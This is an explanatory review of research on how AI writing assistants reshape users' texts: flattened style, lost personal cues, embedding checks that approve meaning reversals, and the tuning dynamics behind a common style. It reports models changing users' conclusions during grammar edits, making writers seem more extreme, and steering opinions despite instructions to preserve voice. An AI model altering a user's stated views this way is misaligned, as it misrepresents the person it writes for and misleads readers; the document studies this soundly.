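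The rewriting experiment is stronger because it compares the same texts before and after. The researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro either rephrase them or rewrite them with the best grammar and any other necessary revisions. According to Nature Asia, rewriting reduced the variation in complexity by 21 to 50 percent. The individual results in the 2025 version are less uniform. Llama halved the variation when it rephrased Reddit stories, but the variation rose by 23 percent, which could be due to chance, when it corrected the grammar of abstracts. GPT-3.5 left the variation unchanged in a further set of student essays.

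All three models were more than two years old when the journal published the paper, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Van Nuenen's results suggest that newer models still narrow variation, though how much depends on the model. Complexity is also only a small part of a voice, since two people can write at the same level of complexity and sound nothing alike.

### Fainter clues to the writer

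A person's style also reveals something about who they are. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict writers' traits from speeches in the US Congress, personal essays, reactions to news stories and Facebook posts, then ran them on AI rewrites of the same texts. The scores below are F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that here gives each category equal weight. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the classifiers' advantage over guessing disappeared on the rewrites.

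| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |

Nature Asia describes the average fall as six percentage points, which is large for classifiers that were not much better than guessing to begin with. They lost a third to a half of their advantage over guessing, and nearly all of it for age.

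The classifiers were trained only on original texts. A classifier trained on rewrites might find clues that these missed, so some of the loss may come from the classifiers rather than the text. The researchers partly address this with a simpler test of whether known links between words and traits still held in the rewrites. The rewrites no longer showed extraverts' different use of pronouns or the tendency of people who value loyalty to mention friends. Neurotic writers still used more words for negative emotions, and the link between gender and words about social life also remained.

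After rewriting, the classifiers more often wrongly judged writers to be older, male or Democratic, and less empathetic than they were. Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari had found the same shift towards older and male in machine translation, with different systems. Human readers may respond differently, so researchers have to test them separately.

### From telling to looking back

Van Nuenen also counted five features that show where a narrator stands in relation to the events. Verbs of action and perception became rarer (*d* = −0.31), as did phrases such as *I walked* and *I saw* (−0.29) and causal words such as *because* (−0.47). Phrases of hindsight such as *looking back* (+0.49) and abstract nouns (+0.58) became more common.

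An invented example shows how these changes combine. *I ran downstairs because I smelled gas* might become *Looking back, the smell of gas was a moment of realization*. The rewrite leaves out what the narrator did and why, and describes a realization instead. If a tenant's account reached a housing officer in that form, the officer would learn how the tenant feels about the events but might have trouble establishing what happened.

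These effects are small to medium, and the counts are crude. For example, a program that recognizes abstract nouns largely by endings such as *-tion* and *-ness* will count the *station* in *police station*. But the results fit the rise in word length and the decline in *I*. The instruction to preserve the voice restored action verbs almost completely and removed most of the extra abstraction, but it did much less to restore the missing reasons (−0.39) or remove the added hindsight (+0.33).

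### Neutral essays and the people who chose them

Stance includes a writer's distance from events, but it matters more whether the writer still holds the same position after using the model. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 Americans, all native English speakers, write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o-mini to use however they liked.

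The 55 people with AI used it very differently, and twelve refused to let it generate any of their essay. The researchers divided this group by how much text people said the model had written, and checked the answers against the transcripts. The 28 light users had less than 40 percent of their essay written by the model, and the other 27 were counted as heavy users. Another model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each essay argued for, argued against or was neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among people without AI. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30 percent, for example, would become about 51 percent.

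Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the AI essays failed to convey what the users actually thought. The experiment can't establish this, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the model but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money has a good reason to let a model write the essay, and would probably have written a neutral one anyway. The researchers set the rule for sorting participants before analysing the results, so they couldn't adjust it to suit the finding, but this didn't make the groups comparable. They asked participants beforehand about their writing habits and attitudes to AI, but not about money and happiness. Comparing all 55 participants in one group with all 45 in the other would have kept the benefit of random assignment, but the 68.9 percent figure doesn't come from that comparison.

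One published transcript shows how hard it is to tell whether a model moved a heavy user toward a middle position or expressed what the user already believed. The user first asked for ideas, and the model offered ten, including that money matters less once people have met their basic needs. The user then asked for an introduction arguing that people need some money but can't find true happiness through money alone.

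The heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice than people without AI felt theirs were, while light users answered much like the people without AI. The same self-selection affects this comparison, but the obvious explanation is that a model wrote most of the heavy users' text. Their essays had about half as many pronouns as those written without AI and relied more on statistics and experts. Two of the published ones cite the same 2010 study of income and happiness and its threshold of $75,000 a year, whereas writers without AI drew on a Jim Carrey quotation and celebrity divorces.

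### The same essays revised by students and by models

The second part of the research has a much better comparison, because it sets AI revisions against ones that students made before ChatGPT existed. In 2021, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

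The students mostly kept their words and added to them, while the models replaced far more. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and increased adjectives by 57 to 90 percent. The students typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5 percent. The models also used more words for both positive and negative feelings, and more of the vocabulary of formal analysis. The decline in personal reference agrees with van Nuenen's result, and this study adds a human baseline, which shows that revision doesn't require such a decline.

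Abdulhai and colleagues report large changes even for what they call minimal edits. However, the prompt for those edits told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, so a model that rewrote the essay was following instructions.

In the main test, the prompt asked the model to revise for grammar, but the model also received the expert's comments on claims, evidence, reasoning and wording, so it had two conflicting requests. When the researchers left the comments out, the distance between the embeddings of the draft and the revision fell from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini. About two thirds of the shift under the grammar instruction therefore depended on the comments. Someone who pastes in a letter and asks only for a grammar check should expect much less change than in the main test.

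Even an edit that changes less of the text can change its argument. One student concluded that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help", and kept that sentence word for word when revising. GPT-5-mini's grammar edit makes that outcome only "likely", and only "in the near term", and adds a recommendation for further testing. These changes do not correct grammar, whatever the expert had asked for. In the earlier example from the same essays, Claude Haiku instead strengthened a claim by deleting a *perhaps*. Because the changes can go in either direction, readers can't allow for them as they could if models always softened a writer's claims.

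Another student began a draft about self-driving cars with an accident that had injured a roommate's friends, weighed both sides, and ended up wary of the cars. In revising it, the student took a firmer position and argued that society should not popularize them. GPT-5-mini's general revision of the same draft has the student say, "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology". Both revisions take a clear position where the draft did not, but only the student could know which position they held.

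Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed a student's conclusion and tended to favour the technology. They support this with examples like these and with maps of embeddings, but they don't count the changed conclusions. The examples prove that models do this, but not how often.

### Reviews of the same papers

People may be more careful when their work has consequences. Abdulhai and colleagues looked at peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine learning conference. A detection program had classed 21 percent of the reviews as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that had one review classed as human-written and one classed as AI-generated, so both reviews assessed the same work.

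The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. (The paper's abstract gives the difference as a full point, which contradicts its own results.) The reasons differed more than the scores. AI reviews were 32 percent less likely to list clarity as a strength and 58 percent less likely to list lack of clarity as a weakness. They praised reproducibility more than twice as often.

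Using the same papers rules out the possibility that reviewers who used AI got better submissions, but not differences between the reviewers. Someone who hands a review to a chatbot may have read the paper less closely, and a person who has not struggled through a badly written paper won't complain about the writing. Without an earlier draft to compare, nobody knows what these reviewers would have said themselves. An author who receives such a review still takes it as a colleague's judgement, though the colleague may never have formed that judgement.

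### What a similarity score can detect

Sourati and colleagues agree with van Nuenen that rewriting preserves meaning, but Abdulhai and colleagues disagree. All three studies rely heavily on embeddings. Sourati and colleagues found that 87 percent of their similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95, while Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI revisions moved further from the draft than the students' own revisions did.

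However, an embedding depends heavily on which words a text contains. In the essay where a model reversed a comparison, the student had in effect written that the benefits do not outweigh the drawbacks, and the model that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. The two clauses contain exactly the same words, so an embedding model that takes little account of word order gives them nearly identical embeddings.

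*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examines automatic checks that accept a text if its embedding is similar enough to that of the original. For each of 20 statements, the researchers compared a version that reversed the meaning with a faithful version in new words, using nine configurations. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal moved the embedding less than the faithful version did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. Such a check would therefore approve the reversal more readily than the faithful version.

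Overlap in wording explains the result. The researchers measured it with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number that occur in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

People usually reverse a statement by inserting *not* or swapping a word, so the reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for the faithful rewrites. When the researchers made the overlap equal, the reversal moved the embedding more than the faithful rewrite did in 29 of 36 comparisons. Embeddings therefore reflect negation, but in ordinary text changed wording has a much larger effect.

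The difficulty arises wherever opposite claims share a vocabulary. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of *I go to school* and *I do not go to school*, which score as highly similar. It traces the problem to the way embedding models learn a word's meaning from the words around it, which tend to be the same for opposites. According to *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026), the main challenge in finding arguments on one side of a question is telling them apart from arguments on the other side, because both repeat the words of the claim.

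This weakens both conclusions about meaning. A rewrite can score above 0.95 even if it has lost a hedge or a verdict. A large shift in an essay's embedding may come from replaced words rather than changed meaning, and the models in Abdulhai and colleagues' study replaced many more words than the students did. The tenant's note and the letter would have a low similarity score even if the letter had kept every claim. The score would easily stay high if a single edit reversed the note's meaning by changing *You're getting nowt off me* to *You're getting rent off me*.

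People can check for changes that the scores miss. Sourati and colleagues had four participants compare 20 rewritten Reddit stories with their originals, and the average similarity rating was 2.97 on a scale from 1 to 3. This suggests that the rewrites kept the gist of the stories, but the top rating allowed for minor differences, and a rater might well count a lost *perhaps* as minor. Stories also seldom have a conclusion that a rewrite could reverse. The students' essays did, but the evidence on those is limited to a handful of published cases. To find out how often rewriting changes a person's claims, someone would have to list the claims in each draft, with their hedges, and check each one against the revision.

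## How readers see the writer, and why writers accept the change

Classifiers too often attribute rewritten texts to men and older people, but only human readers can show whether a landlord or an employer would also see the writer differently. Paul Röttger, Kobi Hackenburg, Hannah Rose Kirk and Christopher Summerfield ran five studies, four of them with human readers, for *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*. They define *distortion* as a systematic difference between how writers come across in AI-assisted text and in their own text.

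### One opinion in two versions

The main study ran in June and July 2025 with 1,501 writers, all adults in the UK. Each writer was given three political propositions drawn at random from a pool of 100. One proposition in the pool was that the country should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. For each proposition, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of 100 words or more.

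An AI model (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used at the time) then wrote a paragraph expressing the same opinion. It received only one of the three things the writer had produced: the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph. If it received the paragraph, it was told to rewrite or improve it without changing the length. Writers could edit the AI version until they felt it reflected their opinion. They then said which version they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone, or that they liked both equally.

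Another 10,017 people read ten paragraphs each, without knowing that AI had written some of them. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative than the writers' own. They also rated the writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, but 3.7 points less angry. Writers seemed better educated, better off, and more likely to be white and native speakers of English when they used AI. Sourati and colleagues likewise found that rewriting amplifies patterns associated with dominant characteristics.

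Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made readers' impressions of writers less accurate. They compared those impressions with the writers' answers to the same questions about themselves, such as how confident they were, though people don't always judge their own knowledge or confidence well. Plenty of people know more about a subject than they can get into a hundred words, but the result makes it hard to argue that AI simply reveals what clumsy writing had hidden.

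The effect on extremity was largest when the model worked from bullet points, even though a bare rating gives it less information. In a later study that used only bullet points, extremity rose by 7.4 points. If bullet points had the same effect in the main study, where each kind of input accounted for about a third of the paragraphs, the increase for bare ratings and full paragraphs must have averaged about 3 points. Bullet points may have a larger effect because a list of reasons for an opinion usually leaves out the writer's doubts, whereas the model can see from a rating of 65 that the writer is only mildly in favour. A full paragraph may include those doubts, though the model can still delete them.

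All three models produced distortions in much the same direction. But everyone in the study was British and wrote about politics, where readers look for a position and probably notice how firmly the writer holds it. Readers of a cover letter or a condolence note might care a great deal about how warm the writer seems and very little about how extreme.

### What writers objected to and what they chose

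Writers edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, and they preferred the AI version to their own 63 percent of the time. Yet when Röttger and colleagues asked writers which changes they would accept from an AI writing tool, most objected to seeming more extreme, and they were also unhappy about seeming less open to changing their minds. They were happiest to seem clearer and more relevant.

Writers may not have noticed the change they objected to. An increase of 4.5 points shows up across thousands of ratings, but someone looking at a single paragraph is unlikely to notice it. The gain in informativeness is about five times as large and much easier to see.

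The second study, with 669 new writers, tested whether a warning would help. Some writers had to acknowledge a pop-up message before they could edit the AI paragraph, and again before they chose between the versions. Depending on the group, the message warned them about the two changes that earlier writers had liked least, told them about the two they had liked most, or mentioned all four. A control group saw no message. None of the messages changed how often people edited or which version they preferred.

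Each group had roughly 150 to 185 writers, who each made three choices, so the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points, though not a large one. The warnings were also general, so a writer who learned that AI tends to make people seem more extreme still had to work out whether their own paragraph did, and which sentence caused it. A warning that marked a specific edit, such as a deleted *perhaps*, might have had more effect.

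Some writers may have accepted a stronger opinion because they had come to hold it. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, researchers gave people an autocomplete tool that suggested text favouring one side of a social issue. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, the attitudes people reported afterwards had moved towards the tool's position. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, found that people who wrote with AI did not notice its influence and felt fully in control. A finished paragraph may well influence writers less than suggestions that appear while they are still composing, particularly if they have already written down their own view, as Röttger's writers had. But if a writer's opinion does move, they have no reason to correct the text, because it now matches what they think.

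People's general statements about AI help can also be a poor guide to what they pick. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of emails and asked which email in each pair they would rather have AI draft. Participants afterwards ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no detectable effect on their choices, which depended mainly on how much effort the email would take. The mismatch is smaller than this suggests, because they ranked effort almost as high as urgency (an average rank of 2.18 out of 4, compared with 2.06). An objection to seeming extreme also differs from a ranking of preferences, because it concerns what a tool may do to someone. A person can sincerely hold that objection and still pick the better-written paragraph.

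That would fit the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which heavy users felt that their essays were not in their own voice but were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone. The heavy users did not report struggling significantly less with the writing, so an easier task may not explain their satisfaction.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that human review is at best a weak safeguard against more opinionated writing. Their writers had little at stake, though, because nobody would hold them to a paragraph written for an online study. A tenant whose letter a housing officer might read has more reason to check it carefully. People also edit when a text is personal and editing is the task. In the experiment by Baumler and colleagues, most participants said they would rather keep editing AI drafts than write such texts alone.

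### Choosing a less extreme draft

The system might be able to correct the distortion if writers don't. In a third study, with 769 writers and bullet points as the only input, Röttger and colleagues tried two ways of making AI paragraphs less extreme. The simpler one was to add 113 words to the prompt, which explained that AI makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and told the model not to distort the writer's stance. The reduction in extremeness was too small to distinguish from chance.

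Other models also shift opinions despite such instructions. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, 2026) had nine models write or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, and told them to preserve the original voice and meaning. The models still moved the opinions in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. One of the nine was GPT-5.6 Luna, which is newer than any model in Röttger's studies. LinkedIn had by then offered a similar tool for improving posts for more than two years.

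This shift differs from an increase in extremity, because a model that pulls every post towards gun control makes supporters sound more extreme and opponents sound milder. Tsirtsis and colleagues also measured opinions by computer, comparing the embedding of each post with the average embeddings of posts for and against. A post could therefore score as more strongly in favour because it used more of the words typical of that side. When they told the models to take various ideological viewpoints, the scores moved in the expected directions, so the method does respond to opinion. But it can't show whether a human reader would notice the difference.

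Röttger and colleagues had more success with *reranking*, in which the model writes several candidates and a program picks one. They used the ratings from the main study to train two *reward models*, programs that predict people's judgments. One takes a finished paragraph and predicts what stance readers will attribute to its writer, from 0 for strongly against to 100 for strongly in favour. The other takes a writer's bullet points and predicts what stance readers would have seen in the paragraph that this person wrote unaided. For each set of bullet points, the AI wrote ten candidates, and the program calculated how much more extreme each one was than the writer:

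$$\delta = |s_{\text{candidate}} - 50| - |s_{\text{writer}} - 50|$$

The two values of $s$ are the predicted stances, and 50 is the neutral midpoint. If δ is positive, the candidate is too extreme and its penalty is 0.688 times δ. If δ is negative, the candidate is too mild and its penalty is 0.448 times the size of δ. The researchers set these weights in proportion to how many writers in the main study objected to each kind of change.

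Suppose the bullet points predict a stance of 70, and three of the candidates are predicted at 85, 74 and 65. Their values of δ are 15, 4 and −5, and their penalties are about 10.3, 2.8 and 2.2. The program picks the candidate at 65, even though the one at 74 is closer, because the weights penalise a stronger stance more than a milder one. The formula also ignores which side a paragraph takes. A candidate at 30 would count as a perfect match for a writer at 70, though the AI would seldom have produced one from that writer's reasons.

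On average, reranking cut the increase in extremity by about 55 percent, from 7.4 points to 3.4, but it did not do so reliably for each writer. On held-out ratings, the reward models were off by about 6 points for paragraphs and 9 for bullet points, so the program could sometimes pick a paragraph that was still too strong or had become too weak.

Writers liked the results less, strictly preferring the AI paragraph to their own in 48.8 percent of cases with reranking, down from 58.9 percent without any remedy. The less extreme paragraphs also lost some of what writers valued, as the AI's boost to their apparent confidence shrank by 27.3 percent, to clarity by 26.9 percent, and to their apparent knowledge by 16.7 percent.

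These losses follow from how readers form impressions. For example, cutting the hedges from "I think landlords should probably have to fix heating within two days, at least in winter" gives "Landlords must fix heating within two days." This is easier to follow and sounds more confident, but it also commits the writer to a more extreme position. A program that selects the less extreme version will tend to choose the one that kept the hedges, so the writer loses the added clarity and confidence too.

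The ratings support this account. Across all the paragraphs, writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and, less strongly, more knowledgeable (0.28). The more closely an impression was tied to extremity, the more reranking reduced the AI's effect on it. The fall in preference may also be partly due to the prompting method used to generate the ten candidates, which makes a model's outputs more varied and could have made them slightly worse. But a general fall in quality would be less likely to produce reductions that follow the correlations so closely.

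Röttger and colleagues suspect that the conflict between reducing distortion and pleasing writers may be difficult to resolve fully. They point out that developers will have little incentive to train more faithful assistants as long as users prefer the distorted text. But the correlation of 0.60 between extremity and apparent confidence means that extremity accounts for only about a third of the variation in confidence, so some paragraphs must seem both confident and moderate. The reranking program scored candidates only on extremity. A program that also scored them on clarity and confidence might please writers more, at least if the model wrote enough candidates to choose from.

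### Trust and persuasion

Writers who use AI may also benefit from how readers treat them. In the fourth study, 802 readers played a game with four rounds. In each round, they received 20p and saw a paragraph that the researchers said another participant had written. They could send any part of the money to the writer, who would supposedly get three times that amount and could return any amount. In fact, the researchers paid back one and a half times whatever the reader sent. The amount sent measured how much the reader trusted the writer after seeing only that paragraph.

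The fifth study measured persuasion by how far readers' views moved towards the side a paragraph took. Nearly 8,000 readers gave their views on political propositions before and after reading a paragraph about each. For comparison, every reader also saw one text on an unrelated subject, such as coral reefs or lighthouses.

Both studies used 400 pairs of paragraphs from the main study. In each pair, a writer wrote one paragraph alone and the AI wrote the other from the same writer's bullet points. Half were the pairs in which AI had changed readers' impressions most, and half were those in which it had changed them least. Röttger and colleagues found that when the distortion was greater, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more and AI writing persuaded them more.

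That doesn't prove that misrepresenting writers makes readers trust them. The researchers measured distortion as the average change across 20 ratings, including informativeness, which changed far more than extremity did. In many of the high-distortion pairs, the AI may just have written a much better paragraph. These pairs also come from different people than the low-distortion pairs, probably weaker writers on average, since a poor paragraph leaves more room for improvement. Whatever the cause, the writer gains from the change and so has a reason to keep it.

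The persuasion result has consequences beyond the two people involved, because a reader who moves towards an AI-assisted paragraph may be moving towards a stronger opinion than its writer holds. Tsirtsis and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how such shifts could accumulate on a social network. Each person's opinion $x$ lies between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), and changes at each step:

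$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda)\sum_j W_{ij}\, f(x_j(t))$$

The first term is the person's original opinion, and λ is how stubbornly they stick to it. (The full model allows a different λ for each person.) The second term is the opinions they read from others, weighted by the influence $W_{ij}$ each person has on them. The function $f$ is the change AI makes to an opinion before anyone reads it.

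Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 with λ = 0.2, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.8. The first posts then express 0.53, a shift of 0.03. Readers move slightly towards those posts and write their next ones based on their new opinions, and the AI shifts those posts too. Opinions eventually settle at about 0.586, so the total change is almost three times the first shift. The total change would be smaller if people were more stubborn.

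Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar amplification in simulations on data from real social networks. The simulated people always average their opinions with one another's, but real people may ignore an opinion they dislike or argue back. Röttger's readers shifted their opinions after reading a single paragraph, but nobody followed them through weeks of reading AI-edited posts.

Readers in the trust and persuasion studies also believed that a person had written what they read. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), researchers told 261 participants how much AI had contributed to various texts. Disclosure generally made the writers seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable, most of all in social and personal writing, though people who knew more about AI minded less. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial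 intelligence*, which reports six studies with nearly 4,000 people in the UK, also found that people judge AI users more harshly, most of all when they use it for love letters, apologies and wedding vows.

A writer could therefore gain a reader's trust with a polished text and lose it when the reader finds out that AI helped write it. Mr Hale knows how the tenant usually writes, so he might guess this at once.

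### More extreme opinions and more neutral essays

Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on AI wrote more neutral essays, which seems to contradict the finding that AI makes people sound more extreme. The most likely explanation is that the models had different information. In Röttger's studies, the writer had always supplied a position first, as a rating, a list of reasons or a finished paragraph, and the model expressed it more firmly than the writer had. Abdulhai's participants could ask for ideas, or for a whole essay, before saying what they thought. In those cases the model often had to supply the position too, and without the writer's opinion, a model may well present both sides.

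No study has tested this explanation, which would require giving the model some people's opinions and withholding others'. It also isn't clear how many of Abdulhai's heavy users stated an opinion before the model started writing. Other differences between the studies could also explain the results. "Does money lead to happiness?" has a familiar middle answer, that money helps up to a point, while a demand for compulsory vaccination invites a yes or a no. Abdulhai's participants also chose how much to use the model, whereas Röttger's writers all received an AI paragraph.

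The measurements can also differ without contradicting each other, because Abdulhai and colleagues counted how many essays took no side, while Röttger and colleagues averaged how extreme the writers seemed. If AI made a few mild supporters sound neutral and everyone else sound much firmer, both numbers would rise.

The students' essays on self-driving cars don't fit the explanation very well. The models had complete drafts that included the students' positions, as in Röttger's paragraph condition, so by this explanation they should mostly have made those positions firmer. Claude Haiku did remove one student's *perhaps*, but GPT-5-mini softened another student's firm conclusion. So a model can weaken an opinion even when the writer has stated it plainly.

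## Why language models pull towards a common style

The three models in Röttger's main study came from different companies, yet they changed readers' impressions of writers in much the same way. Van Nuenen's three models also moved all thirteen of his style markers in the same direction. The companies presumably share the cause, which could lie in the text that models learn from, how they learn and choose words, the tuning that turns them into assistants, or how they interpret a request.

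### Uneven text and likely words

A language model first learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that such collections overrepresent dominant languages and cultures. The common style that models drift towards therefore reflects English-speaking and better-off populations. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that models imitate the styles of different genres better in English than in Czech, probably because English dominates their training data. Li and colleagues similarly traced overly literal translation to training examples.

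Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani also attribute this pull to prediction itself, which they say favours probable continuations and smooths over outliers, but this is doubtful as an account of training. A model scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 60 percent of writers would continue a sentence with *nothing* and 40 percent with *nowt*, the model should assign the words those probabilities, and it would be penalised heavily for ruling out *nowt* whenever the word appeared. Drawing words at random with those probabilities would preserve the variety among writers, although the model might give *nowt* to writers who wouldn't use it.

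The variety can disappear at the next step, *decoding*, when software picks words using the model's probabilities. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called *temperature*, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 the split stays at 60/40, at 0.5 it becomes about 69/31, and near 0 the software always picks *nothing*. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, when continuing texts, matched human variation very well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last at 0.

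But random decoding doesn't restore much variety in chatbots. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each at a temperature of 1. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Something must already have narrowed the probabilities before decoding.

### Before and after tuning

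Tuning is the most obvious possible cause of the common style. Developers train the original predictor, called a *base model*, on example answers and then usually apply preference tuning. Some experiments have compared models before and after these steps.

In an early study, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 writers, who wrote 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3, a base model, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Writers accepted about 70 percent of the suggestions from each model, and each model supplied roughly a third of the text in the essays written with it.

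The researchers summarized each essay as a list of key points and measured how much its wording overlapped with that of other essays on the same topic. The average overlap was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. The effect was small and came from the model's contributions, since the sentences people wrote themselves were as varied as before. InstructGPT's tuning included example answers as well as ratings, so the experiment can't show which reduced the variety.

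For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models roughly the first 500 words of thousands of texts, including podcasts, fiction and academic papers, and had them write 500 more in the same style. They then used 66 grammatical and stylistic features to compare the results with what the human authors had written next.

The tuned versions of Llama 3 and OpenAI's tuned GPT-4o wrote denser prose with more nouns. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in *she left, slamming the door*, at 5.3 times the human rate, and nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as *development*, at 2.1 times. The base versions of Llama 3 used these features at close to human rates. *Tapestry* appeared in 23 percent of GPT-4o's texts. Tuned models also used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did, so they may remove a phrase such as *bugger all*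 when rewriting. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

### How a taste for the familiar sharpens a model

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of how tuning makes a model's answers less varied. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If the people who rate a model's answers share this *typicality bias*, they will score a conventional answer above an unusual one of equal quality, and tuning will amplify their preference.

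Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the base model gives to a response $y$. The base model has learned from a vast amount of text, so $p(y)$ can stand for how typical the response is. The reward is then

$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log p(y),$$

where $u(y)$ is the response's true quality and α is the strength of the bias. Tuning looks for new probabilities $q(y)$ that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the base model:

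$$\max_q\ \sum_y q(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if tuning changes nothing, and β sets how heavily the developer penalizes change. The two sums combine into one:

$$-\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This is largest when $q(y)$ is proportional to $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Substituting the reward, and using the fact that $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log p(y)}$ equals $p(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, gives

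$$q(y) \propto p(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(y)/\beta}.$$

For two responses of equal quality, the last factor cancels and only the power remains. If α is positive, the exponent is above 1, so tuning sharpens the distribution, as a low temperature does. The table shows the effect on a choice between a common and a rarer wording.

| Exponent | Slightly more common wording | Much more common wording |
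|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 60 / 40 | 95 / 5 |
| 2 | 69 / 31 | 99.7 / 0.3 |
| 3 | 77 / 23 | 99.99 / 0.01 |

Sharpening reduces rare wordings by the largest factor. A dialect word that the base model uses one time in 20 appears about one time in 360 at an exponent of 2, and one time in 6,900 at an exponent of 3. Small shifts also add up over a text. If writing a letter involves ten independent 60/40 choices, the chance that the model picks the more common option every time rises from 0.6 percent to 7.5 percent at an exponent of 3.

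### Testing for typicality bias

To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a set of AI answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, then computed how probable each answer was under two base models. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65. An answer one standard deviation above average in typicality was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than one a standard deviation below.

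They also tested five smaller base models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52 to 62 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of the datasets, so the results don't reflect human preferences alone.

The test has a weakness, because two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organized answer is probably both more predictable and more helpful than a muddled one, so a rater who prefers it may not be biased. Some of the estimated α could therefore belong in $u(y)$.

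The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because the derivation uses the log probability of the whole response, while the test used the average per token. In a response of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average amounts to about 0.003 on the total, so β would also have to be about 0.003 to produce an exponent of 2. The test is decent evidence for the direction of the effect, but little evidence of its size.

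*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximizing average reward itself pushes a model towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only limits this. The formula also allows for this effect, through the factor $e^{u(y)/\beta}$. Suppose raters score a cheerful closing line 0.1 higher than a plain one, and β is 0.05. The factor then favours the cheerful line by $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, which turns an even split between the two lines into 88/12. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model, even without typicality bias.

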